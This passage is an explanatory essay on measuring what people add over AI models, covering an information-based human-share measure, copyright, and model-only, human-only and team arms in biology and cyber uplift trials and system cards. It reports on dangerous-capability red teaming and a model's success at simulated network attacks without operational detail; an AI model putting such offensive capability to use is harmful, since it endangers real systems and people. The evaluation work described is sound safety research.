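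The measure does have practical strengths. Companies often don't reveal their models' probabilities, but Llama-3's seem to work as a substitute, since Llama-3 also put texts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash in the expected order. Telling the model to use rare words or to imitate human writing, two obvious ways to cheat, barely changed the scores.

### Estimating a minimum from the text alone

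A teacher or publisher often has only the finished text. The person's input to the model could have been anything, including the entire text with a request to repeat it. Xie and colleagues therefore estimate the least a person must have supplied for a model to plausibly write the text.

The person's minimum contribution can be estimated by setting a ceiling on how surprising a model's output can plausibly be, per token, once the model has its input. Suppose the 400-bit poem is 400 tokens long and the ceiling is 0.8 bits per token. With the right input, the poem would carry at most 400 × 0.8 = 320 bits of surprise for the model. At least 80 of the 400 bits must therefore have come from the person, so the minimum contribution is 80 / 400 = 0.2, which is consistent with the 0.25 calculated from the actual notes. If a poem of the same length carried only 300 bits, the result would be slightly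 negative, meaning that a model could plausibly have written it with almost no human input.

This estimate agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs. However, the minimum isn't guaranteed. Xie and colleagues set the ceiling by having models respond to 2,500 real prompts and adding one standard deviation to the average surprise per token. If those results followed a bell curve, about one output in six would be above the ceiling, and the estimated minimum for those texts would exceed the person's actual contribution.

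The method also works as an AI detector. In four collections of texts, a randomly chosen human text got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen AI text 96% to 99% of the time. But the estimate is higher for less predictable writing, so a person who writes plain, conventional prose without any help could get a very low one.

### Random names, good ideas and plain sentences

Suppose someone picks 40 names at random from a phone book and asks a model for a story that uses all of them in order. If each name carries 10 bits that the model could not have guessed, the list supplies 400 bits. If the whole story carries 1,000 bits for a model that has not seen the list, the measured human contribution is 0.40, even though picking the names took no thought and including them probably made the story worse. Someone who pastes in another person's poem and asks the model to polish it could score even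 higher, because the measure counts everything a user enters as the user's own.

The measure can give too little credit to a short but brilliant idea. Xie and colleagues include a real request for a 50-word description of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse. The animal was the user's idea, but the user's measured contribution was only 16%. It would probably have been lower if the user had asked for 500 words. In another real case, a user asked a model to rewrite a story to address its hero as "you". The measured contribution was 93% because the user had pasted in the story.

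Expertise can have almost no effect on the measure. Suppose a toxicologist spends three hours reading studies and then tells the model to include the sentence "No safe dose has been established for children." The model might well have written that anyway, so the sentence carries only 12 bits, or 0.3% of a 4,000-bit report. A regulator may still base its whole decision on that sentence, because the toxicologist checked that it was true and the model would only have been guessing.

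Choosing among drafts also adds very little to the measured human contribution. Picking one of 64 equally likely drafts supplies log₂ 64 = 6 bits, or 1.5% of a 400-bit poem, and a calculation that covers only what the person typed leaves out even those. But an editor who throws away 63 bad poems and keeps the good one may be the reason the final poem is good.

The measure therefore shows how much the person's input helps a particular model predict the text. It doesn't measure quality, effort or responsibility for mistakes, and Xie and colleagues warn against treating information as creativity or originality. To find out how the copywriter's ten-word idea affected the poster, the regulator should have the model make posters with and without it and show both sets to parents. Assessing effort and responsibility requires other evidence, such as a record of the work and an agreement about who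 answers for errors.

### Copyright and human control

Xie and colleagues mention using a measure of the human share to decide who can claim copyright in a work made with AI. They urge caution, because editing, selecting and arranging a model's output may legally count as significant creative work.

*How Little Human Control Is Too Little For Copyright Claims*, a 2026 paper by Tsinghua University law professor Jiang, raises a deeper objection to relying on shares. Some courts ask whether the user had enough control over what the AI produced. Jiang argues that this test penalizes ambitious work because, as a work becomes more complex, the machine's contribution grows faster than the user's. The user may contribute more and still seem to have less control.

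The information measure has the same property. Someone who supplies 100 bits of a 400-bit poem has a share of 0.25. If they supply 300 bits of a 3,000-bit story, their share is 0.10, although they contributed three times as much information. A court that required a share of 0.20 would protect the poem but not the story.

Jiang would instead ask whether people need the incentive of copyright to create such works, and whether protection would take much away from the public. Users who claimed more would have to prove more. Someone who only wanted to stop others from copying an entire story might not need to separate their part from the AI's in much detail, but someone who claimed a character or a plot would have to show that it was theirs.

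A model-only baseline could help answer the question about incentives. If a model regularly produces stories as good as the user's from a one-line request, the public gains little from rewarding the user for another one. The case for protection is stronger if the user's story is much better than anything the model produces alone, even if the model wrote most of the words.

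## Model-only scores in safety evaluations

People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities want to know how much a model helps someone who intends harm but lacks the training to do it alone. A high score for the person and model together therefore concerns them, whereas it would not concern a publisher measuring what a writer adds to a model.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three ways to test how much a model would help an attacker. In automated tests, the model answers questions or completes longer tasks by itself. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model and judge how much help it would give. In uplift trials, one group of people does a task with the model and another does it without. Automated tests are quick and easy to repeat, but they leave out the back-and-forth between a person and a model. Uplift trials include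 this interaction but can take months.

Suppose novices with only the internet answer 5% of a set of hard biology questions correctly, novices with the model answer 25%, and the model alone answers 50%. An evaluator who tested only the model would report twice the score these novices reached with it. One who compared only the two human groups would find an uplift of 20 points, but would miss that the novices could have doubled their score by copying the model's answers. The uplift could more than double if people learned to use the same model better.

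*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. In the main result of the largest public laboratory trial, for example, uplift was negative.

### Novices, models and experts

Most uplift trials have no model-only arm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) included one, along with a group of experts who worked without AI. The tasks were done entirely on computers and involved knowledge that could be used for research or to cause harm.

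The eight sets of tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems to programming. Time limits ran from 90 minutes for a question to 13 hours for the longest task. Novices in the human-only arm could search the web but not use AI. Those in the team arm could also use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers.

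In the study, ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so differences in ability between people mattered less. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the coding and other long tasks. Each worked in only one condition and typically did one task.

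Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or to about three and a half times its original level. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which means an accuracy of about 18%.

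Novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them, while experts scored 0.222. On one coding task, models raised the average score from 0.167 to 0.778. The novices' scores with models compared less favorably with those of models working alone.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts without AI | Contribution over the model |
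|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.325 | −0.239 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 0.413 | 0.411 (average) | 0.310 | 0.002 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 | – | −0.183 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 (average) | – | 0.171 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best) | – | 0.067 |

On the MBCT and LAB-Bench, novices would have scored higher by submitting a model's answers. On the HPCT they tied with the average model, so the best model almost certainly beat them. Humanity's Last Exam is the only test where people appear to have added something to even the best model's performance.

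Zhang and colleagues suggest that under-reliance on the models explains part of the gap, since novices who deferred to them more tended to score higher. But the novices also had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. Someone attempting real harm would have no answer key and would have to work out which answers to trust.

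### Unequal conditions

The conditions on the written tests favored the novices over the models. The models received a zero-shot prompt, which gives the question without any worked examples, and could not discuss the question or revise their answers. Novices had at least 90 minutes per question and could use several models, the web and Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report. The models still outscored the novices on the MBCT and LAB-Bench, and better elicitation would probably have widened their lead.

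The novices also had more time than the experts, who got 15 to 30 minutes per question. Experts could use any resource except AI and colleagues. The study found that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but this doesn't show that they would beat experts who had 90 minutes. It also doesn't show how experts would do with models, which may be the more dangerous combination.

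The result on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence that people added anything. The study used only 18 of its questions, with one participant on each, and a score of 0.278 matches 5 correct answers out of 18. Someone with the best model's success rate of 0.211 would get about 4 right on average, and would get 5 or more right by luck about a third of the time.

Some participants also found exam questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early. A single answer found this way would account for most of the lead over the best model. Zhang and colleagues take the result as a sign that working with models over several rounds helps on more open-ended questions. That may be true, but 18 questions, some of them compromised, can't establish it.

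The longest task, Long-Form Virology, had different problems. Novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, which probably left less for a model to contribute, while models working alone had to find the literature. Two of the four models tested refused most or all of the task and received zeros, which lowered the model-only average. The researchers also accidentally left a section out of the instructions for people, so they graded one part of the task on seven criteria for people and ten for models.

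The team and model-only arms also differed in which models they used. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it, while about a third of all messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A comparison with the best model alone may therefore involve a model that the novices hardly used.

All the written-test results for novices come from ten people. Most were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a strong motive. But some had experience testing or prompting models, which most novices lack.

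### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience did hands-on laboratory work. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, randomly assigning 77 people to use leading models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

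Participants used low-risk materials to work on five tasks that represent skills used in making viruses, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no instructions on how to do the tasks. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from checked the results. Active Site gives the success rates in a summary of the trial.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
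| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models and five without them did so, an uplift of −1.4 percentage points. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead. Among all participants, the groups did not differ significantly on any individual task, although the difference for growing cells came close to statistical significance.

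Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Completion rates were also higher among people with models for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and these people succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

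The trial therefore suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely. It was too small to establish much more. Its designers had expected about 19% of people without models and 40% of people with them to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes an earlier pilot, argues that such studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do, because nobody currently uses the results for a simple yes-or-no decision. The Active Site trial partly supports this view, since its record of each step showed progress that the main outcome missed. But AI developers do have to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, which is harder without an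 estimate of the effect's size.

The trial had no model-only arm because a chatbot can't do physical lab work. The nearest equivalent was the models' scores on written biology tests, which the researchers had used to choose the models. Leading models outperform experts on such tests, but in the laboratory they gave novices at most modest help. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and those who used models more were no better at growing cells.

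Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write the questions on those tests, whereas novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. For example, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

An evaluator could come closer to a model-only arm by asking people to follow a model's instructions exactly, without using their own judgment. This would measure the quality of the model's plan, although some failures would still be due to the participants' clumsiness.

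### Does testing the model alone underestimate risk?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that AI researchers should test how well models and people work together instead of focusing on whether models beat people. They cite misuse evaluations as good practice because these essentially test a human-AI team. They write that "focusing on the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks", but offer no figures to support this.

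Zhang and colleagues' results mostly count against the claim. The model-only score was nearly twice that of novices using models on the MBCT, and about 1.4 times as high on LAB-Bench. Humanity's Last Exam is the only written test in the table that clearly fits the claim, but its evidence is weak. The Active Site trial can't provide the same comparison, but a prediction based on the models' written-test scores would probably have overestimated the uplift it found. Forecasters surveyed for a companion study did overestimate it, predicting that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would complete the core tasks.

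The claim is more convincing if it concerns the harm an AI could do on its own. A chatbot alone would have completed none of the laboratory tasks, so counting only what it could do by itself would put the risk at zero, even if it were an excellent teacher. But most evaluators use a model's test score to estimate how much the model could help someone, and in these two studies the score overestimated how much it helped novices.

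Both studies also tested only novices. Experts can notice a model's errors and supply what it lacks, so an expert working with a model may well do better than the model alone. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the company's tests of the model and its safeguards, reports that the model's performance on scientific tasks rose with the user's expertise. Kulveit and colleagues could therefore be right about expert users even if they are wrong about novices.

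They propose keeping model-only tests for quick screening, using simulated people for early studies of teamwork, and testing with real people before deployment. Neither study gives a reason to reject this plan.

A model-only score will underestimate risk if poor elicitation or refusals hide what the model can do, or if the user knows things that the model doesn't. An average score can also underestimate risk because an attacker can make many attempts and may need only one to work.

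A model-only score will overestimate what users can accomplish with the model if they ignore its good answers or can't recognize its bad ones. It will also be too high if the test scores each step separately but the task requires every step to succeed. A model that gets each of five steps right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will get all five right only 33% of the time.

Even when novices score below the model, the model's score can be a better guide than theirs to what a slightly wiser user could do, because copying an answer takes no expertise. Reporting only the novices' average would understate how much help was available to them.

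A model's score is irrelevant if something other than knowledge holds people back. Someone without equipment, materials or practical skill may gain little from a perfect set of answers. The score is also irrelevant if the internet already provides what the model does. If novices can answer 88% of a set of questions with a search engine, a model that answers 90% adds almost nothing to the danger. Measuring what novices can do without the model requires a human-only arm.

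Computer attacks are the clearest case in which a model-only score measures the danger directly, because the model can carry out the work itself. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model averaged 100% success on individual challenges in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws. It succeeded at 52% of the evasion challenges. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. An evaluator can reach that conclusion without watching a novice use the model, but would still need study arms with human participants to measure how much the model adds to what skilled hackers can already do.

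### How system cards combine the arms

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 combine model-only tests, expert opinions and trials with people. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview has the most complete comparison. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

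| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical failures (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Six biologists with only the internet did significantly worse than those with Mythos Preview, so the model provided uplift. But the biologists who used the model, despite having doctorates, didn't clearly improve on what it did alone with a good set of tools. Their plans averaged 0.3 more failures than the model's, though with so few plans that difference could easily be chance.

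One biologist working with Mythos Preview produced a plan with two critical failures, fewer than any of the model's own plans, which had three to five. For misuse, the best plan may matter more than the average one. But there were 12 people and only 5 model runs, so the people had more chances to produce an unusually good plan. A fair comparison of the best plans would need equal numbers. Every plan would have failed as written, and Anthropic notes that even a perfect plan would be difficult for experts to carry out.

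The same card reports a model-only test, the Virology Capabilities Test, on which Mythos Preview scored 0.574, more than twice the expert average of 0.221. But the planning trial found that neither the model nor trained biologists using it could produce a complete plan. Someone who saw only the test score might wrongly conclude that the model could replace a virologist.

Anthropic also has a better-matched comparison of models with people working alone. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave 57 skilled people a problem in biological sequence design and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Models got two hours of tool use and eight attempts each. The data were unpublished, so the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. On average, Mythos Preview scored higher than three quarters of the people. This is good evidence about one skill, but the comparison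 didn't include people working with models.

The June card describes several trials with people but no model-only arm for them. In one, seven chemists had access to Claude Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. In another, Anthropic paired biologists with specialists in using AI models and had each pair plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three pairs included a plant disease expert and three a general microbiologist. Two of the pairs with a microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease expert on both scientific quality and feasibility, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had canceled out the experts' advantage.

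With six pairs, this is weak evidence. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The same result could also occur if specialists had a modest advantage but were unlucky. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, specialist pairs did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from generalists' plans.

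This exercise compares two kinds of team, so it measures what specialist knowledge adds to a biologist who already has the model. That is useful for judging whether a model could replace scarce experts. But as in the Procter & Gamble experiment, the model may have written most of every plan. Scoring a plan the model wrote alone from the same brief would help show whether it did. If that plan scored as well as the teams' plans, a would-be attacker might not need a biologist for this part of the work.

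Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 calls automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging biological risk in its most capable models. It adds that these tests are meant to elicit the most a model can do and may miss what happens when people use the model for real research. Its red teams found, for example, that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. A model-only test can count those mistakes but can't show which users would catch them.

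In the September card, Anthropic also says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This saves a lot of work and is reasonable if a new model is no better than one that people have already tested. It is riskier if the earlier trials were small or users have since got better at working with models, because the team score can then rise while the model-only score stays the same.

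## How the baseline moves as models improve

Users get better at working with a model, but models usually change faster. In the running example, the toxicologists score 60 alone, the assistant scores 70 and the two together score 75. An older assistant might score 40 and a later one 90, while the toxicologists' skills stay the same.

| Assistant | Human-only | Model-only | Team | Uplift | Contribution over the model |
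|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 | 40 | 68 | 8 | 28 |
| Current | 60 | 70 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| Later | 60 | 90 | 88 | 28 | −2 |

Uplift more than triples, while contribution over the model falls from 28 points to −2. The toxicologists haven't changed, so the drop in the last column doesn't mean they became worse at their jobs. Both figures describe a particular group of people working with one model on one date.

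The toxicologists' measured contribution fell by 30 points because the model-only score rose by 50 points while the team's score rose by only 20. This change in the model-only score over time is called baseline drift. The older model made many mistakes that the toxicologists could fix. The newer model makes few, and they sometimes overrule it when it is right.

Some of the shrinkage is unavoidable on a 100-point scale, because nobody can add more than 10 points to a model that scores 90. One way to correct for this is to divide the contribution by the points the model missed. The toxicologists recovered 28 of the older assistant's 60 missing points (47%) but only 5 of the current one's 30 (17%), so the scale's upper limit doesn't explain all of the shrinkage.

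As models improved, human candidates lost most of their lead over them on Anthropic's take-home test. The information measure of human contribution can also shrink when a stronger model predicts more of a text by itself.

### Drift without a new model

The baseline can shift when a company releases a new model or updates an existing one without changing its name. Suppose the toxicologists write their reports in March, when the assistant alone would score 70, and the regulator doesn't run the model-only arm until May. If an update in April raises the assistant's score to 74, the toxicologists' contribution will be measured as 1 point instead of 5. Running both arms in the same weeks mostly avoids this. The regulator could also give the assistant the same 30 tasks every week and investigate if the score changes more than usual.

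Elicitation also improves as people learn which prompts and tools suit a model. Suppose the current assistant scores 70 with the old prompt and 75 with a new one, while the later assistant scores 82 with the old prompt and 90 with the new one. Of the 20-point rise from 70 to 90, the new model accounts for 12 points and the new prompt for 5, and the other 3 appear only when both change. The toxicologists' measured contribution was also 5 points, so all of it may have come from a weak prompt in the model-only arm, unless the better prompt would have helped the team as well.

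### When a baseline becomes affordable

Cost limits how strong a baseline an evaluator can run. If a good report from an AI agent costs $500, five runs on each of 100 additives would cost $250,000. The regulator would probably settle for a single run of a cheaper system on each additive, which would make the toxicologists' contribution look larger than it is.

Cost won't be an excuse for long. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, the regulator's $250,000 baseline would cost about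 $19,000 after one year and $1,500 after two. The regulator could then run one every month.

Prices fall at different rates for different tasks and at different times. Roodman and Bye found that they fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for games. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slow to under 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

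Lower prices can raise the baseline even if no model improves. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, a budget that buys one try this year will buy 13 next year. In the earlier example, where a model succeeds on 30% of independent tries, this raises the chance of success from 30% to about 99% for a client who can tell which try worked.

But these figures are for a fixed level of performance, and an evaluator who wants the best available model may save nothing. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiled more than 21,000 posted prices for AI services. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by about half each year, much slower than 13-fold. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and their token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

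Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs less per token than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, at its maximum setting it costs $26.54 and takes about 44 minutes per task in a standard set of tests. At that price, the regulator's 500 runs would cost about $13,000. This year's best baseline therefore still needs a budget, even though last year's has become a routine expense.

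### Expert work that ends up in the baseline

Suppose a toxicologist discovers that a food dye turns into something harmful when baked, and the regulator publishes the report. The next model trains on the report and answers questions about that dye correctly, and perhaps questions about some related dyes. Measured against this model, the toxicologist adds nothing on dyes, even though the model's answers are correct because of the toxicologist's work.

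The regulator should use the new model as its baseline if it is deciding whether to pay for another report on the same dye. To judge whether the first report was worth the money, it should use the model available when the toxicologist wrote it. Even that comparison leaves out the report's value to everyone who later uses the new model. Measuring how much a particular body of expert work contributed to a model would require retraining the model without that work, which would be extremely expensive for a leading model.

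If the regulator paid toxicologists according to how much they added beyond the latest model, it would also give them an incentive not to publish their findings.

### Questions that models had failed

Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly a model can catch up with expert work, and how a test can exaggerate the change. Almost 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote questions for it, with $500,000 in prizes available (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). Experts had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question could go forward only if the models couldn't solve it or, for multiple-choice questions, if on average they did worse than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 met this standard, and human reviewers then helped cut these to 2,500.

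The exam therefore collects cases in which an expert knew something that the models of late 2024 couldn't supply. It isn't a fair sample of what experts know, since models could answer many of their other questions. OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set in the original paper, 8.0%. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design".

An invented example shows how large this selection effect can be. Out of 1,000 questions, a model always gets 400 right, always gets 500 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 100. It answers each question once and gets about 450 right, and the organizers keep the 550 it missed. If it takes the test again on those 550, it will get about 25 right, half of the 50 it missed by bad luck, and score about 4.5%. An expert who knows half of the answers, independently of which ones the model knows, scores about 50% on either set. The expert's lead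 grows from about 5 points on all the questions to more than 45 on the ones the organizers kept.

The selection also inflates later progress. A second model that is exactly as good as the first but has unrelated weaknesses would score about 45% on the 550 questions, which would look like a tenfold improvement. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are inflated in the same way, but probably by much less, because real models share many weaknesses and the exam used several models as its filter.

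Still, selection can't plausibly explain most of the later rise in scores. By early 2026, the top score on the public leaderboard was about 38%, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on comparing human and model reasoning. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools, which may account for some of the final jump. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI notes that tests designed to be hard for years now become too easy within months (Stanford HAI, 2026).

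The experts who wrote the questions presumably know as much as they did in 2024. But a client who needed one of them then could now get the right answer to such a question from a model about three times out of four. The organizers published the questions, which may have helped the models. They also kept a second set private, so that a model that had only memorized the public questions would do noticeably worse on the private ones.

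### Tasks that are harder to score

Phan and colleagues wrote that even a high score on their exam would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents can conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents produced. This suggests that progress on exams is a poor guide to progress on research, but it doesn't measure what a human researcher would have added, because reviewers also reject many papers by people.

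Epoch AI found something similar when it tried six models on tasks from its own work, according to the summary in *Our latest work*, its list of publications. None of the models met the standard it sets for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on its capabilities index. OpenAI's figures for unaided work by its agents also varied widely across types of task.

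Experts' margin over the model can shrink on tasks that are easy to score without shrinking on the rest of the job. Suppose toxicologists spend half their time calculating safe doses and the other half deciding which studies to trust and what to ask the manufacturer. As the model improves, their contribution over it falls from 5 points to −2 on dose calculations but stays at 15 on the other work. Their average contribution across the job falls from 10 points to 6.5, but an evaluator who tests only the calculations will report that it has disappeared.

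The 15 points are invented, though. A regulator that has never measured that half of the job can't assume its toxicologists add much there, especially since experts have an obvious interest in believing that their real value lies in work nobody has tested.

### People change too

So far the toxicologists have always scored 60 alone, but real people's skills change. Suppose that after a year of daily use they score 80 with the current assistant, because they have learned when to trust it, and 52 without it, because they are out of practice. Uplift rises from 15 points to 28, the same as with the later assistant in the table, although the model has not improved. Five of the 13 extra points come from better use of the assistant and eight from lost skill. Contribution over the model rises only from 5 to 10, because it doesn't depend on the human-only score.

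The regulator should use 52 as the human-only score if it wants to know what would happen if the assistant broke down tomorrow. To find out how much its reports have improved since it bought the assistant, it should use 60, which it can do only if somebody measured the toxicologists' work before the purchase.

A human-only arm can also fail because people won't take part in it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tried to repeat its early 2025 experiment on software developers. In the original, experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

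The second experiment began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks now took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the experiment was losing the people and tasks for which AI mattered most. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

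Withholding tasks from an experiment can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of five tasks and eight hours on each of the others, for a total of 45 hours out of 100. If the developer withholds four of the tasks on which AI saves eight hours, the experiment covers 60 hours of work and measures a saving of 13 hours, or 22%, which is less than half the real saving of 45%.

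Enthusiasm for AI was one problem. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some also produced different work with AI, such as more tests or documentation, so comparing hours didn't capture the full effect of AI.

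METR is considering several new designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but they would no longer be working on projects they had picked themselves. Having each developer use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce selection bias among tasks, but METR expects it to worsen selection bias among developers and make real effects harder to detect.

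An evaluator who can't recruit a human-only arm can still measure what experts add over the model alone. This may become easier than comparing against a human-only arm, as models become able to do more tasks alone and fewer people are willing to work without them.

### Keeping old comparisons useful

One remedy for drift is to freeze the baseline. The regulator picks a model, records its version, prompt and date, and compares every year's trainees with it. This is the right way to find out whether trainees are improving, but only if they all use the frozen model too. If trainees who use the later assistant score 88, they appear to add 18 points to the current assistant's frozen score of 70, although the later assistant would have scored 90 on its own.

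Companies also withdraw old models, and then the regulator can't run the baseline on new tasks. It could avoid this by using an open model, which anyone can download and keep. In a review of its 2025 research, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading ones. A baseline using such a model would therefore start slightly out of date and fall further behind as the leading models improve.

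Comparing old human work with a new model's output takes little new work, because the human part already exists. The regulator could have the latest model write versions of 100 old reports and ask examiners to mark both sets together, so that any change in marking standards affects both. The result would help the regulator decide whether to commission similar reports today, but it wouldn't show that the old ones had been a waste of money.

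The old reports may be in the model's training data. Suppose the model scores 94 on additives whose reports the regulator published and 84 on those whose reports it kept private. The published cases might be easier, so the regulator should also test an older model trained before any of the reports came out. If that model scores 71 on the published cases and 69 on the private ones, easier cases explain about 2 points of the 10-point gap, and the other 8 probably come from training on the reports.

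A third option is to report a curve over model versions instead of a single number. Epoch AI does this for its capabilities index, which lists each leading model with its release date, score and margin of error. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the index since September 2024. Gringras and Salahshoor found a 10-point gap between the models in a typical paper and the best ones available, which is eight or nine months of progress at that pace.

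Plotting a curve requires no new human work if the experts work without AI. Subtracting model scores of 40, 70 and 90 from the toxicologists' solo score of 60 gives contributions of 20, −10 and −30. When experts work with AI, each point on the curve needs a new team arm. People who repeat the same tasks will remember them, and if different people do the tasks, some of the change may be due to differences between the people. Few organizations will pay for more than two or three points.

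Fresh tasks protect best against leaked answers but are usually the most expensive remedy. Leaks can distort the measured speed of drift even where they seem harmless. When Zhu dropped benchmarks that showed signs of models having trained on the answers, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly change in quality-adjusted prices shifted by about two thirds of its original size. So even if old and new tasks rank models in the same order, they may not show the baseline rising equally fast.

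New tasks may also be easier or harder than the old ones. Keeping the same few secret tasks in every year's set lets the evaluator check this. The evaluator also has to keep new tasks that current models can already do, or the selection effect in Humanity's Last Exam will recur.

A regulator with a modest budget could combine these remedies by running the leading model every few months on 50 unpublished cases, replacing some of the cases each year, and keeping the dated results. It could then pay for a new team arm only when the model-only score had risen by as much as the toxicologists last added, which is 5 points with the current assistant.
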